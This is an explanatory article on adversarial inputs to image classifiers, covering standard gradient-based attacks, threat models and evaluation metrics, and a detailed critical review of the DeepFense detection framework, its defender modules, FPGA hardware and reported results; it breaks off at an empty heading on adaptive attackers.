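# DeepFense and other defences against adversarial inputs, and how they are evaluated

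## Adversarial inputs, attackers and defences

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most papers call it an "adversarial example" or "adversarial sample". The standard cases come from image classification. An attacker adds a faint pattern of pixel changes to a photograph that a neural network labels correctly, and the network then gives it a different label, although it looks the same to a person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described the effect in deep networks, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defences ever since. One such defence is DeepFense, a framework that runs extra models beside a network to flag suspicious inputs. Whether a defence works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

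### The attacker's problem

Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a maximisation over a set of allowed changes, which in the usual case is

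$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make. If $\delta$ is within this budget and the model gives $x+\delta$ a wrong label, then $x+\delta$ is an adversarial input.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* poses the problem the other way round, by fixing a wrong label and looking for the smallest change to the input that produces it. Researchers using this version report the average size of the change needed. Readers cannot tell from that average how many inputs would still be classified correctly if changes were limited to a particular size $\varepsilon$, which is what researchers report when they fix the limit instead.

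Measuring the size of a change to an input requires a distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. An image from MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits that much of this literature uses, has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change every pixel by 0.1, which gives an L2 length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. An L2 budget of 2.8 allows that change too, but it also allows the attacker to turn seven pixels from pure black to pure white. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the pixel scale. Some papers use a pixel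 scale from 0 to 255, where a budget of 16 is equivalent to about 0.06 on the unit scale.

None of these distances accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Researchers use their judgement to set the budget, which stands in for whether the altered input still looks like the same thing.

### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the best-known explanation of adversarial examples, which starts from a linear model. Let the score for a class be a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises the score most by moving each pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term of $w^\top \delta$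 is then positive, so for $n$ pixels with weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

If a linear model takes 784 pixels and has weights of size 0.05, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can shift the score by up to $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 784 = 3.92$, although no single pixel contributes more than 0.005. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class model, lowering it by 3.92, from 2 to −1.92, reduces confidence in the right class from 88% to 13%.

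Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $0.1 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$, smaller by a factor of 28. Tolerating noise is therefore poor evidence that a network can tolerate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a version of this by training networks on randomly perturbed digits. Those networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

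It is less clear how far the argument applies to deep networks. Many deep networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions and act as a linear function on each. Taken literally, the linear explanation requires an input and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more boundaries along the attack direction than along a random one. But when Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions, the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings can both be true, since the score can rise at a fairly steady rate even as the path crosses many small regions. The arithmetic above seems to explain reasonably well how tiny changes add up, but not to describe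 the network accurately.

### Five attacks

The handful of attacks that recur in later results all use the gradient of a loss or score with respect to the input, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would change that loss or score. Anyone who has the network can compute this gradient.

**Fast gradient sign (FGS, also FGSM)** is the linear argument turned into a procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient once and move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

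$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method gave a shallow classifier an error rate of 99.9%. It is crude and takes little computation, and later researchers mostly use it as a baseline.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the **basic iterative method (BIM)**, which takes many small FGS steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. **Projected gradient descent (PGD)**, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is nearly the same, but it starts from a random point inside the budget and can be rerun from many such points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were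 tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that PGD might miss rare, worse inputs.

**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change to an input that alters its label, whatever the new label is. For a linear classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, this is exactly the shortest step to the decision boundary, which has length $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. For a network, DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of the approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On a small MNIST network, the average change had 0.2 times the L2 norm of the image, while FGS needed a change with the same norm as the image.

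**The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack** also seeks a small L2 change, but usually towards a chosen label $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ before conversion to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes class $t$ ahead of its rivals. A search over the constant $c$ finds the balance. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far ahead $t$ should get. At $\kappa = 0$ the attacker is content with a bare win. A larger $\kappa$ gives an input deeper inside the wrong class, at the price of a bigger change, and Carlini and Wagner proposed such inputs for attacks that must carry over from one model to another. They also tried seven versions of the second term and found a threefold difference in quality between best and worst. The worst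 was the loss that earlier work had most often suggested, which is a warning about how much a failed attack proves.

### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker may change

At one extreme, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can improve an input by repeatedly testing it on the model, which is called a query attack. A transfer attack doesn't need these repeated tests, because the attacker builds adversarial inputs on a different model, and they often work on the target too.

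An attacker who has the victim model (the network under protection) can compute its gradients and run any of the five attacks directly. The attack is unaware if the attacker does not know that a defence exists, and adaptive if the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from the difference between these two settings.

Unfortunately the usual vocabulary hides it. "White-box" means that the attacker has full access to something, and authors differ over whether the something includes the defence. *A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks* (2019) resorts to "complete white box" for an attacker who knows the defence. The work on DeepFense shows how slippery the terms get even within one research group:

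- Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017), in *DeepFense*, use "adaptive white-box" for an attacker who knows both the victim model and its defenders, and "black-box" for one who is unaware of the defence. Yet in their main detection tests that unaware attacker "knows everything about the model".
- In a magazine article on the same method, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, in *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, define a black-box attacker as one who sees only outputs. They then put the label "black-box" on a table of results against FGS, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, all of which need gradients.
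- The attacks on three rival defences appear as "white-box" in the paper and as "gray-box" in the article, with identical numbers.

The term "white-box" can mean that the attacker had access to only the model or to both the model and the defence, so it is useful to check which applies to any result described this way.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker complete knowledge of an image classifier but very little control over its input. They printed the adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. A large fraction still fooled the classifier. They contrast this with work in which the attacker could alter only the pixels on a pair of spectacle frames, but by any amount. A small L-infinity budget describes an attacker who can set every pixel exactly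 but must keep each change small. It therefore fits neither the printouts nor the spectacles very well, and is better suited to file uploads than to street signs.

### Where defences act

Some defences, such as adversarial training, change how the network is trained. The developer generates adversarial inputs against the network as it learns and trains it to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the loss on each input within the budget and the developer chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

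Other defences leave the network unchanged and clean the input first, which is also called purification when a generative model does the cleaning. A typical tool is a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean images from corrupted ones. Rounding the pixel values is a much simpler method. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small teaching study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) rounded attacked MNIST digits to 16 grey levels and raised accuracy on them from 32.47% to 46.56%. They had generated the digits against the network without rounding, so the attack did not account for the defence. An attacker who knows about a cleaning step can often treat the cleaner and the classifier as one network and take gradients through both.

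A detector rejects inputs that look wrong, for instance because they lie far from the training data, rather than trying to recover the right label. DeepFense is a defence of this kind. Randomised defences make the system unpredictable. *MTDeep* (2017) borrows "moving target defence" from computer security, where the defender keeps changing the configuration so that the attacker has no fixed target to study. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated budget alters the output. Unlike claims for the other defences, this guarantee does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried. Defences can also combine these approaches, and a certified defence may well use special training or randomness.

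### Measuring success

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker goes after each one within the budget. In practice researchers measure it by running attacks, and an attack can only show that an adversarial input exists. It cannot show that none does. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack gives a flattering number. The MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues, undefended and 98.63% accurate on clean digits, shows how much the figure moves with the budget and the attack:

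| L-infinity budget ε | Accuracy under FGS | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 |

At a budget of 0.15, someone who ran only FGS would credit this network with nearly twice the robustness that PGD leaves it.

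Detectors are evaluated with other measures. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags by mistake. Most detectors compute a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds gives a curve. The area under it, the AUC, summarises the detector's performance in one number, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Equivalently, the AUC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random legitimate one.

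Two detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. Suppose detector A scores 95 of 100 legitimate inputs below every adversarial input and the other five above every adversarial input. Its AUC is 0.95. Detector B scores 90 of 100 adversarial inputs above every legitimate one and scatters the remaining ten evenly among the legitimate inputs. Its AUC is $0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.5$, also 0.95. But B can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, while A can't catch any without also flagging 5% of legitimate inputs. If a service receives 100,000 inputs a day and ten are adversarial, A raises about 5,000 false alarms to find those ten. Only about one alarm in 500 is real, so few operators would keep using it.

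Rouhani and colleagues report that DeepFense, with 16 defender modules on MNIST, achieved AUCs between 0.989 and 0.996 against attackers unaware of the defence. In a separate test against an adaptive attack, also with 16 modules on MNIST, the false positive rate was 8.4% at one of two threshold settings and 27.6% at the other.

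## How DeepFense detects adversarial inputs

DeepFense comes from the University of California San Diego, where Bita Rouhani was a doctoral student of Farinaz Koushanfar. In *CuRTAIL* (2017), Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues proposed that the extra models should reject any input whose features are unusual for the label the victim model gives it. They called this scheme modular robust redundancy. The group later replaced the CuRTAIL preprint with *DeepFense*, which kept the scheme, changed parts of the method and moved the checks onto special hardware. The paper therefore carries a 2017 date, although Rouhani and colleagues presented it in November 2018 at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design in San Diego. Rouhani's thesis, *Succinct and Assured Machine Learning* (2018), describes the hardware more fully, and Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues published a journal version in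 2020 under the older name, *CuRTAIL*. In April 2026, El Kheir, Das and colleagues released an unrelated toolkit for detecting speech deepfakes, also named DeepFense.

### Where adversarial inputs land

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features at that layer. Rouhani and colleagues start from the observation that training images reach only a small part of the space of possible features. The MNIST network in their tests has 500 features in its second-to-last layer. Splitting the range of each of 16 of those features in half divides the space into $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ regions, more than the 60,000 MNIST training images. The network still assigns a label everywhere in the space, including in regions with no training images.

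Rouhani and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial inputs land in these rarely visited regions. Their magazine article illustrates this with two classes of points that a single measurement separates perfectly. Adding a second, irrelevant measurement leaves the classes just as separable, but many different boundary lines now classify every training point correctly, and some of them slant into regions with no training points. An attacker can change the irrelevant measurement until a point crosses such a line. The researchers propose letting the system answer "don't know" for inputs in these regions.

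This claim about where the changed input ends up differs from the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is about how small changes add up. The CuRTAIL paper also accepts a version of that explanation, in which a small change grows as it passes through successive layers, but the detector relies only on the first claim.

As evidence, Rouhani and colleagues describe a test in which they attacked a small MNIST network with FGS and measured how far each digit's features lay from the average for the class the network assigned. Adversarial digits tended to lie farther from that average than legitimate ones, but the two groups overlapped enough that a simple cutoff would have caused many false alarms.

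That supports a modest version of the hypothesis, that an attacker who is only trying to change the label tends to produce inputs in unusual regions. Nothing in FGS steers an image towards typical features, so it is unlikely to produce them by accident. A stronger version is that well-covered regions contain few or no adversarial inputs, and testing it requires an attacker who searches for them there. The group's conjecture that information about the density of the data could make a model arbitrarily robust depends on the stronger version.

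### Latent defenders

A latent defender is a defender module that checks the features at one hidden layer. To build one, the developer copies the victim model with all its parameters and inserts a normalisation step at the chosen layer. This step rescales the feature vector $f(x)$ to length 1, so only its direction matters.

The developer then trains the copy a little further, at a tenth of the victim's learning rate, with an extra term added to the usual classification loss:

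$$\gamma\Big[\,\|C^{y}-f(x)\|_2^2\;-\;\sum_{i\neq y}\|C^{i}-f(x)\|_2^2\;+\;\sum_i\big(\|C^{i}\|_2-1\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $C^i$ is a centre for class $i$, a point that training adjusts along with the network. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.01 in the group's experiments. The expression in brackets has three parts:

- $\|C^{y}-f(x)\|_2^2$ is the squared distance from an image's features to the centre of its own class. Minimising it packs each class tightly.
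- The sum over the other classes has a minus sign, so training pushes the features away from the wrong centres.
- The last sum penalises any centre whose length differs from 1. Without it, the loss could fall without limit as the centres flew off to infinity.

Rouhani and colleagues describe the last part as keeping the centres at length 1, but the penalty as printed is too weak to do that. With ten equally common classes, each centre is a wrong centre for nine images in ten, so the distance terms contribute $(0.1-0.9)\|C\|^2 = -0.8\|C\|^2$ on average, which cancels most of the $+\|C\|^2$ from the penalty. The total is therefore smallest when the centres have a length of five or more. This probably does no harm, because the finished detector measures distances from the average features of each class, and the features have length 1.

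Finally, to set a threshold, the developer runs legitimate training images through the copy and records how far each image's features fall from the average for its class. A security parameter (SP) between 0 and 100% then determines the threshold. In Rouhani and colleagues' CuRTAIL paper, an SP of 10% means that 10% of the legitimate training images fall beyond the threshold. A higher SP therefore gives a lower threshold, and the developer can change the SP without retraining anything.

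The CuRTAIL version fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and computed the probability of the features under it. DeepFense instead compresses the features with principal component analysis (PCA), keeping more than 99% of their variation, and then uses Euclidean distance. On MNIST, PCA reduces the features to 10 numbers.

Suppose an attacker has altered a 3 so that the victim labels it 8. The defender computes its own features for the image and measures their distance from the centre for 8, the victim's label. If we ignore the PCA step and treat the centre as a unit vector, features at an angle $\theta$ from it lie at a distance of $2\sin(\theta/2)$. If 99% of the legitimate 8s in the training data are within 20° of the centre, SP = 1% gives a threshold of about 0.35. If the altered 3's features are 60° from the centre, their distance is 1, so the defender flags the image. To avoid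 being flagged, the attacker must also move the defender's features close to the centre for 8.

The security parameter describes the training data and does not reliably predict the false positive rate on new inputs. In the group's MNIST test with a single defender, a setting of 1% gave a false positive rate of 2.9%, and a setting of 5% gave 6.9%. This is presumably because fine-tuning clusters the training images more tightly than images the defender has never seen.

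Rouhani and colleagues claim that this design does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the victim unchanged. That is true of the victim's labels, but the system withholds an answer that was probably right with every false alarm. They also call the method unsupervised, meaning that the defenders are trained without adversarial inputs. Training still requires the correct labels, which appear in the loss above.

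### Training defenders against one another

An attacker who knows about a single latent defender can take gradients through it, just as they can through the victim model. DeepFense can therefore place several defenders at the same layer and train them in sequence, so a change that fools one is likely to fail against the next.

The developer trains the first defender as described above. For each training image $x$, the developer then computes

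$$\eta = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\|C^{y}-f(x)\|_2^2,$$

which is the direction in pixel space that pulls the image's features away from their proper centre fastest. The next defender trains on $x+\eta$, with the pixels clipped to their valid range. It learns to place near the correct centre the very images that its predecessor would place far away. Each further defender trains on images perturbed against the one before it, in what Rouhani calls a Markov chain of defenders.

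To get the altered 3 past one defender, the attacker needs a change that moves the image's features away from the centre for 3 and towards the centre for 8. But the next defender is trained to keep images changed in this way near the centre for 3, so it should measure a large distance from the centre for 8 and flag the image. This is what Rouhani and colleagues mean by calling the defenders negatively correlated.

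The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, except that each defender trains on changes aimed at its predecessor instead of at itself, and each change is a single gradient step. The claim about training without adversarial inputs is a bit strained, because the perturbed images, though not attacks on the victim, are made in much the same way. The formula also has no factor for step size, so taken literally, the images move further where the gradient is steeper.

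It isn't obvious how much protection the chain gives. Each defender trains on changes aimed at one predecessor, but an attacker can search for a single change that brings the features close to the wrong centre in all of them at once. Rouhani and colleagues argue only that such a change has to be larger.

### Input defenders

Latent defenders are neural networks with the victim's architecture, so they may share some of its weaknesses. The input defender instead applies an older signal-processing technique to the pixels. It rebuilds the image from pieces common in legitimate images of the same class, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of tampering.

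The developer first learns a dictionary for each class, a set of small patches that combine to form the patches seen in real images. For class $i$, let the columns of $Z^i$ be patches cut from training images. The developer solves

$$\min_{D^i,\,V^i}\ \tfrac12\|Z^i-D^iV^i\|_2^2+\beta\|V^i\|_1,$$

with every column of the dictionary $D^i$ fixed at length 1. The matrix $V^i$ holds the weights that rebuild each patch from the dictionary, and the penalty $\beta\|V^i\|_1$ drives most of those weights to zero. Each patch then uses only a few dictionary entries. In the CuRTAIL experiments, Rouhani and colleagues took 30 random patches from every training image and learned 225 entries per class. Their patches were 7 by 7 pixels for MNIST, 8 by 8 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 16 by 16 for ImageNet (larger photographs).

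The defender chooses a dictionary using the label that the victim model gives a new image, then cuts the image into non-overlapping patches and rebuilds each one by orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). This algorithm picks the dictionary entry that best matches the patch, finds the best weights for all the entries picked so far, and subtracts their weighted sum from the patch. It repeats these steps with the remainder until it has picked a set number of entries. Small, irregular pixel changes tend to stay in the remainder because no dictionary entry resembles them.

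The defender scores the reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}(\mathrm{MAX})-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE}),$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. A low PSNR means a poor match. The threshold again comes from legitimate training images of the class.

This check catches large perturbations more easily than small ones. As a rough example, suppose that pixels range from 0 to 1 and the dictionary typically rebuilds a clean digit with an MSE of 0.005, which is a PSNR of 23.0. An FGS attack that moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ raises the MSE by up to $\varepsilon^2$ if the dictionary can't reproduce any of the change. With that full increase, the PSNR falls to 21.2 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, which may well be within the normal spread for clean digits.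 At $\varepsilon=0.25$ it falls to 11.7, and the attack is easy to spot.

In the CuRTAIL tests on MNIST, input defenders helped mainly against FGS perturbations above about 0.25, while the latent defender was enough for smaller ones. Separate dictionaries for each class probably add little on MNIST, because 7-by-7 patches of pen stroke look similar across digits. Rouhani and colleagues describe the input defenders as non-differentiable, and left them out of the adaptive test to make the comparison with other defences fair.

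### Combining the flags

Each defender gives a flag $d_n$, which is 1 if the input falls outside its threshold and 0 otherwise. DeepFense combines the flags of $N$ defenders with a formula called the noisy OR:

$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid d_1,\dots,d_N)=1-\prod_{n=1}^{N}(1-P_n)^{d_n}.$$

$P_n$ is the estimated probability that an input is adversarial, given that defender $n$ has flagged it. DeepFense raises an alarm when the result is at least 0.5.

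Suppose two defenders with $P=0.9$ and $P=0.4$ both flag an input. The result is $1-(0.1\times0.6)=0.94$, and the system raises an alarm. If only the weaker defender flags it, the result is 0.4 and there is no alarm. If two defenders with $P=0.4$ both flag it, the result is $1-0.6^2=0.64$, which is enough to raise an alarm.

A defender that does not flag the input has no effect on the result, because $(1-P_n)^0=1$. One flag from a defender with $P=0.9$ therefore raises the alarm even if fifteen others do not flag the input. When every $P_n$ is at least 0.5, any one flag is enough to raise the alarm.

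To estimate $P_n$, Rouhani takes part of the training data, creates adversarial inputs from it with several attacks, and counts the flags:

$$P_n=\frac{M_{\text{true}}}{M_{\text{true}}+M_{\text{false}}},$$

where $M_{\text{true}}$ is the number of adversarial inputs that the defender flags and $M_{\text{false}}$ the number of legitimate ones. So the method does use adversarial inputs, to calibrate the defenders if not to train them. The choice of attacks also matters here, since a defender that catches FGS easily but often misses Carlini-Wagner inputs will score better on a set with more FGS in it.

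A bigger difficulty is that $P_n$ depends on the mix of inputs in the calibration set. For example, if a defender flags 95% of adversarial inputs and 5% of legitimate ones, a calibration set with 1,000 of each gives $P=950/(950+50)=0.95$. With 20 adversarial inputs and 1,000 legitimate ones, the same defender gets $P=19/(19+50)\approx0.28$. If all the defenders are like this one, a single flag is enough to raise the alarm when $P=0.95$. When $P\approx0.28$, two flags give a combined value of only 0.47, so it takes three.

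Calibrating at the rate of attacks that the operator expects in practice works poorly when attacks are rare. If ten inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, $P$ falls to about 0.0019, and it would take more than 360 flags for the noisy OR to reach 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, if the defenders made their errors independently, each flag would multiply the odds of an attack by $0.95/0.05=19$, and four flags from four defenders would bring the probability to about 93%. The noisy OR fails here because each $P_n$ already includes the low rate of attacks, so the formula counts that rate again with every flag. $P_n$ is therefore better treated as a tuning weight than as the chance that a flagged input is an attack.

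The CuRTAIL paper combined its latent defenders differently, weighting each according to the sensitivity of its layer. Rouhani and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest eigenvalue of the layer's parameters divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, using absolute values. A layer with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.5, while one with five equal eigenvalues scores 0.2. They reasoned that a layer dominated by one direction strongly amplifies any change in that direction. The main experiments did little to test these weights, though, because they used only one latent defender and one input defender.

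### Running the checks in time

A latent defender has the victim's architecture, so it needs about as much computation as the victim does. With 16 of them, each input takes roughly 17 times as much computation as the victim alone. Running them one after another would also take about 17 times as long, a serious problem for the vehicles and drones DeepFense is meant for. But the latent defenders can all run at once, alongside the victim, because they don't need each other's results and need the victim's label only for the final distance check. An input defender has to wait a little longer because it needs the label to choose a dictionary.

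Rouhani and colleagues run the checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure for a particular job. Most neural-network hardware handles standard layers well, but DeepFense also needs steps that ordinary networks lack, such as comparing features with a class centre and running OMP. The designer can build circuits for these steps on an FPGA. The PCA step needs no special circuit because it is a matrix multiplication, which fits onto the end of the defender as one more layer.

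Rouhani's thesis describes two ways to divide a latent defender's work among the FPGA's processing units. The units can share a single input, with each computing some of a layer's outputs, or each unit can process a separate input. DeepFense chooses between these according to the network and the chip. Adding units doesn't always help, because a layer's size may not divide evenly among them.

OMP is the slowest part of the input defender. Its running time is roughly proportional to $n(kl+k^2)$ for a patch of $n$ pixels, a dictionary of $l$ entries and $k$ entries per reconstruction. With the MNIST dictionaries from CuRTAIL and five entries per patch, that is $49\times(5\times225+25)=56{,}350$ steps per patch, or about 900,000 for the 16 patches in a digit. Much of this work is adding up long lists of products. The FPGA design adds the numbers in pairs in parallel, then adds pairs of the results,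 so a list of 64 takes six rounds instead of 63 separate steps. The defender also skips calculating the final weights of the dictionary entries, because it needs only the size of the remainder.

A customisation tool decides how many defenders to run. It takes the developer's limits on time, arithmetic circuits and fast memory, and looks for the number of defenders $N_{\text{def}}$ and of processing units per defender $N_{PU}$ that give the most robustness subject to

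$$T_{\text{def}}^{\max}\le T_u,\qquad N_{\text{def}}\,N_{PU}\,DSP_{PU}\le R_u,$$

$$N_{PU}\Big[\max_i \mathrm{size}(W^i)+\max_i\big(|X^i|+|X^{i+1}|\big)\Big]\le M_u.$$

The first condition keeps the defenders' running time within the limit $T_u$. In the second, $DSP_{PU}$ is the number of multiply-and-add circuits in each processing unit, and $R_u$ is the number available. The third compares the fast memory $M_u$ with the space needed for the largest layer's parameters $W^i$ and the largest pair of neighbouring layers' values, $X^i$ and $X^{i+1}$. The tool first subtracts OMP's fixed resource use from these limits.

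If a chip has 200 multiply-and-add circuits and each processing unit uses five, it has room for 40 units. The developer could have eight defenders with five units each, or four faster ones with ten. The tool tries each possible number of units per defender ($N_{PU}$) and solves for the number of defenders. The "robustness" it maximises has no separate formula, and in effect the tool adds defenders as long as time and hardware allow.

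Rouhani and colleagues tested speed on two FPGA boards, a small Zynq and a more expensive UltraScale. They compared these with two low-power Nvidia computers, the Jetson TK1 and the stronger TX2. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs, the UltraScale could run eight defenders at 1,400 images a second, while the TX2's processor could run only one at that speed. The extra defenders raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.96, so faster hardware improved detection in this case.

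The group also measured performance per watt, the number of inputs processed per second divided by the power used. The table gives each FPGA's average advantage and the ratio between the two, which is calculated from the published figures.

| Compared with | Zynq advantage | UltraScale advantage | UltraScale ÷ Zynq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TK1, processor only | 38× | 193× | 5.1 |
| Jetson TX2, processor only | 6.2× | 31.7× | 5.1 |
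| Jetson TK1, with graphics chip | 9× | 45.7× | 5.1 |
| Jetson TX2, with graphics chip | 2.74× | 41.5× | 15.1 |

The last row looks wrong. The ratio compares the same two FPGAs each time, so it should be about the same in every row. A ratio of 5.1 would put the UltraScale's advantage over the TX2 at about 14×. Averaging over several datasets could shift the ratio somewhat, but probably not threefold. Perhaps someone typed 41.5 instead of 14.5, though that is only a guess.

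The abstract's claim of "up to two orders of magnitude performance improvement" matches the 193× figure, which is the gain in energy efficiency over the CPU of the weaker Jetson. The advantage over a GPU is much smaller. The FPGA power figures are estimates from design software. These tests used only one latent and one input defender, whereas the group's best detection results on MNIST used 16 latent defenders.

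DeepFense's speed results come from the small networks and boards of 2018, and later work on hardware-accelerated defences has turned to other threats or methods. CLEANN (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) applies sparse reconstruction to Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and triggers with a particular pattern in the input. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) returns to adversarial inputs but doesn't use separate defender models. Its hardware randomly removes parts of the victim network as it runs, and removes more when the network is more confident about a suspected adversarial input.

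## What the tests of DeepFense and similar detectors show

In tests from around 2018, Rouhani and colleagues found that DeepFense did well on several datasets against attackers unaware of the defence. They tested it against an adaptive attacker in only one experiment, on MNIST. With 16 defenders, that attacker succeeded on 16% or 34% of images, depending on the threshold.

### Attackers who don't know about the defenders

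The magazine article by Rouhani and colleagues gives AUCs for five attacks: FGS, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner L2 and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels a lot.

| Attack | MNIST, 16 defenders | CIFAR-10, 16 defenders | ImageNet, 1 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 0.996 | 0.911 | 0.881 |
| BIM | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.820 |
| DeepFool | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.908 |
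| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.907 |
| JSMA | 0.995 | 0.966 | – |

The drop in AUC from 0.996 on MNIST to 0.911 on CIFAR-10 may mean a much larger drop in the share of attacks caught. As an illustration, if suspicion scores followed bell curves of equal width for legitimate and adversarial inputs, a threshold that flags 1% of legitimate inputs would catch about 92% of attacks on MNIST but only about 34% on CIFAR-10. The article gives only AUCs for this test, so the actual detection rates at a low false positive rate could be better or worse.

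Rouhani and colleagues say the decline fits their hypothesis, because richer images leave more of the feature space unexplored. That may be right, but the decline also means the method is weaker on the kind of images people would most want to protect. The ImageNet column is harder to interpret because the group used only one defender there, given the computation required, so some of the drop may come from having fewer defenders. They also call the dataset "mini-ImageNet", normally a smaller subset, in the text but ImageNet in the table.

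The conference paper by Rouhani and colleagues lists these attack settings for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN:

- **FGS:** ε of 0.01 and 0.05 on all three datasets, 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.2 on MNIST only.
- **BIM:** ε of 0.001 and 0.002, with 5, 10 or 20 iterations on all three datasets and also 50 or 100 on MNIST.
- **DeepFool:** between 2 and 100 iterations.
- **Carlini-Wagner L2:** confidence κ of 0 and 10 on all three datasets, up to 40 on SVHN and up to 70 on CIFAR-10, with 500 iterations and 10 search steps.

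For BIM, ε more likely means the size of each step than the total budget. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a total budget of 0.002 would be about half a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding the pixels would remove the whole attack. A hundred steps of 0.002 could move a pixel by up to 0.2, the same as the largest FGS setting on MNIST.

Several of the other attack settings are mild. FGS at ε = 0.05 lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points on the undefended MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues. If DeepFense's victim model behaves similarly, FGS changes the predicted labels of few digits at ε = 0.01 or 0.05, and those digits were probably close to a decision boundary already.

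Such borderline digits are also among the hardest for the defenders. In the article, Rouhani and colleagues write that attacks that fool several models at once come mostly from ambiguous digits, such as a 5 that resembles a 3 or a 4 that resembles a 9. They note that a person might mislabel some of these too, and suggest a narrower definition of adversarial inputs that excludes them. This is reasonable for individual images, but leaving out the hard cases would also raise a detector's score without improving the detector.

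### An attacker who knows about the defenders

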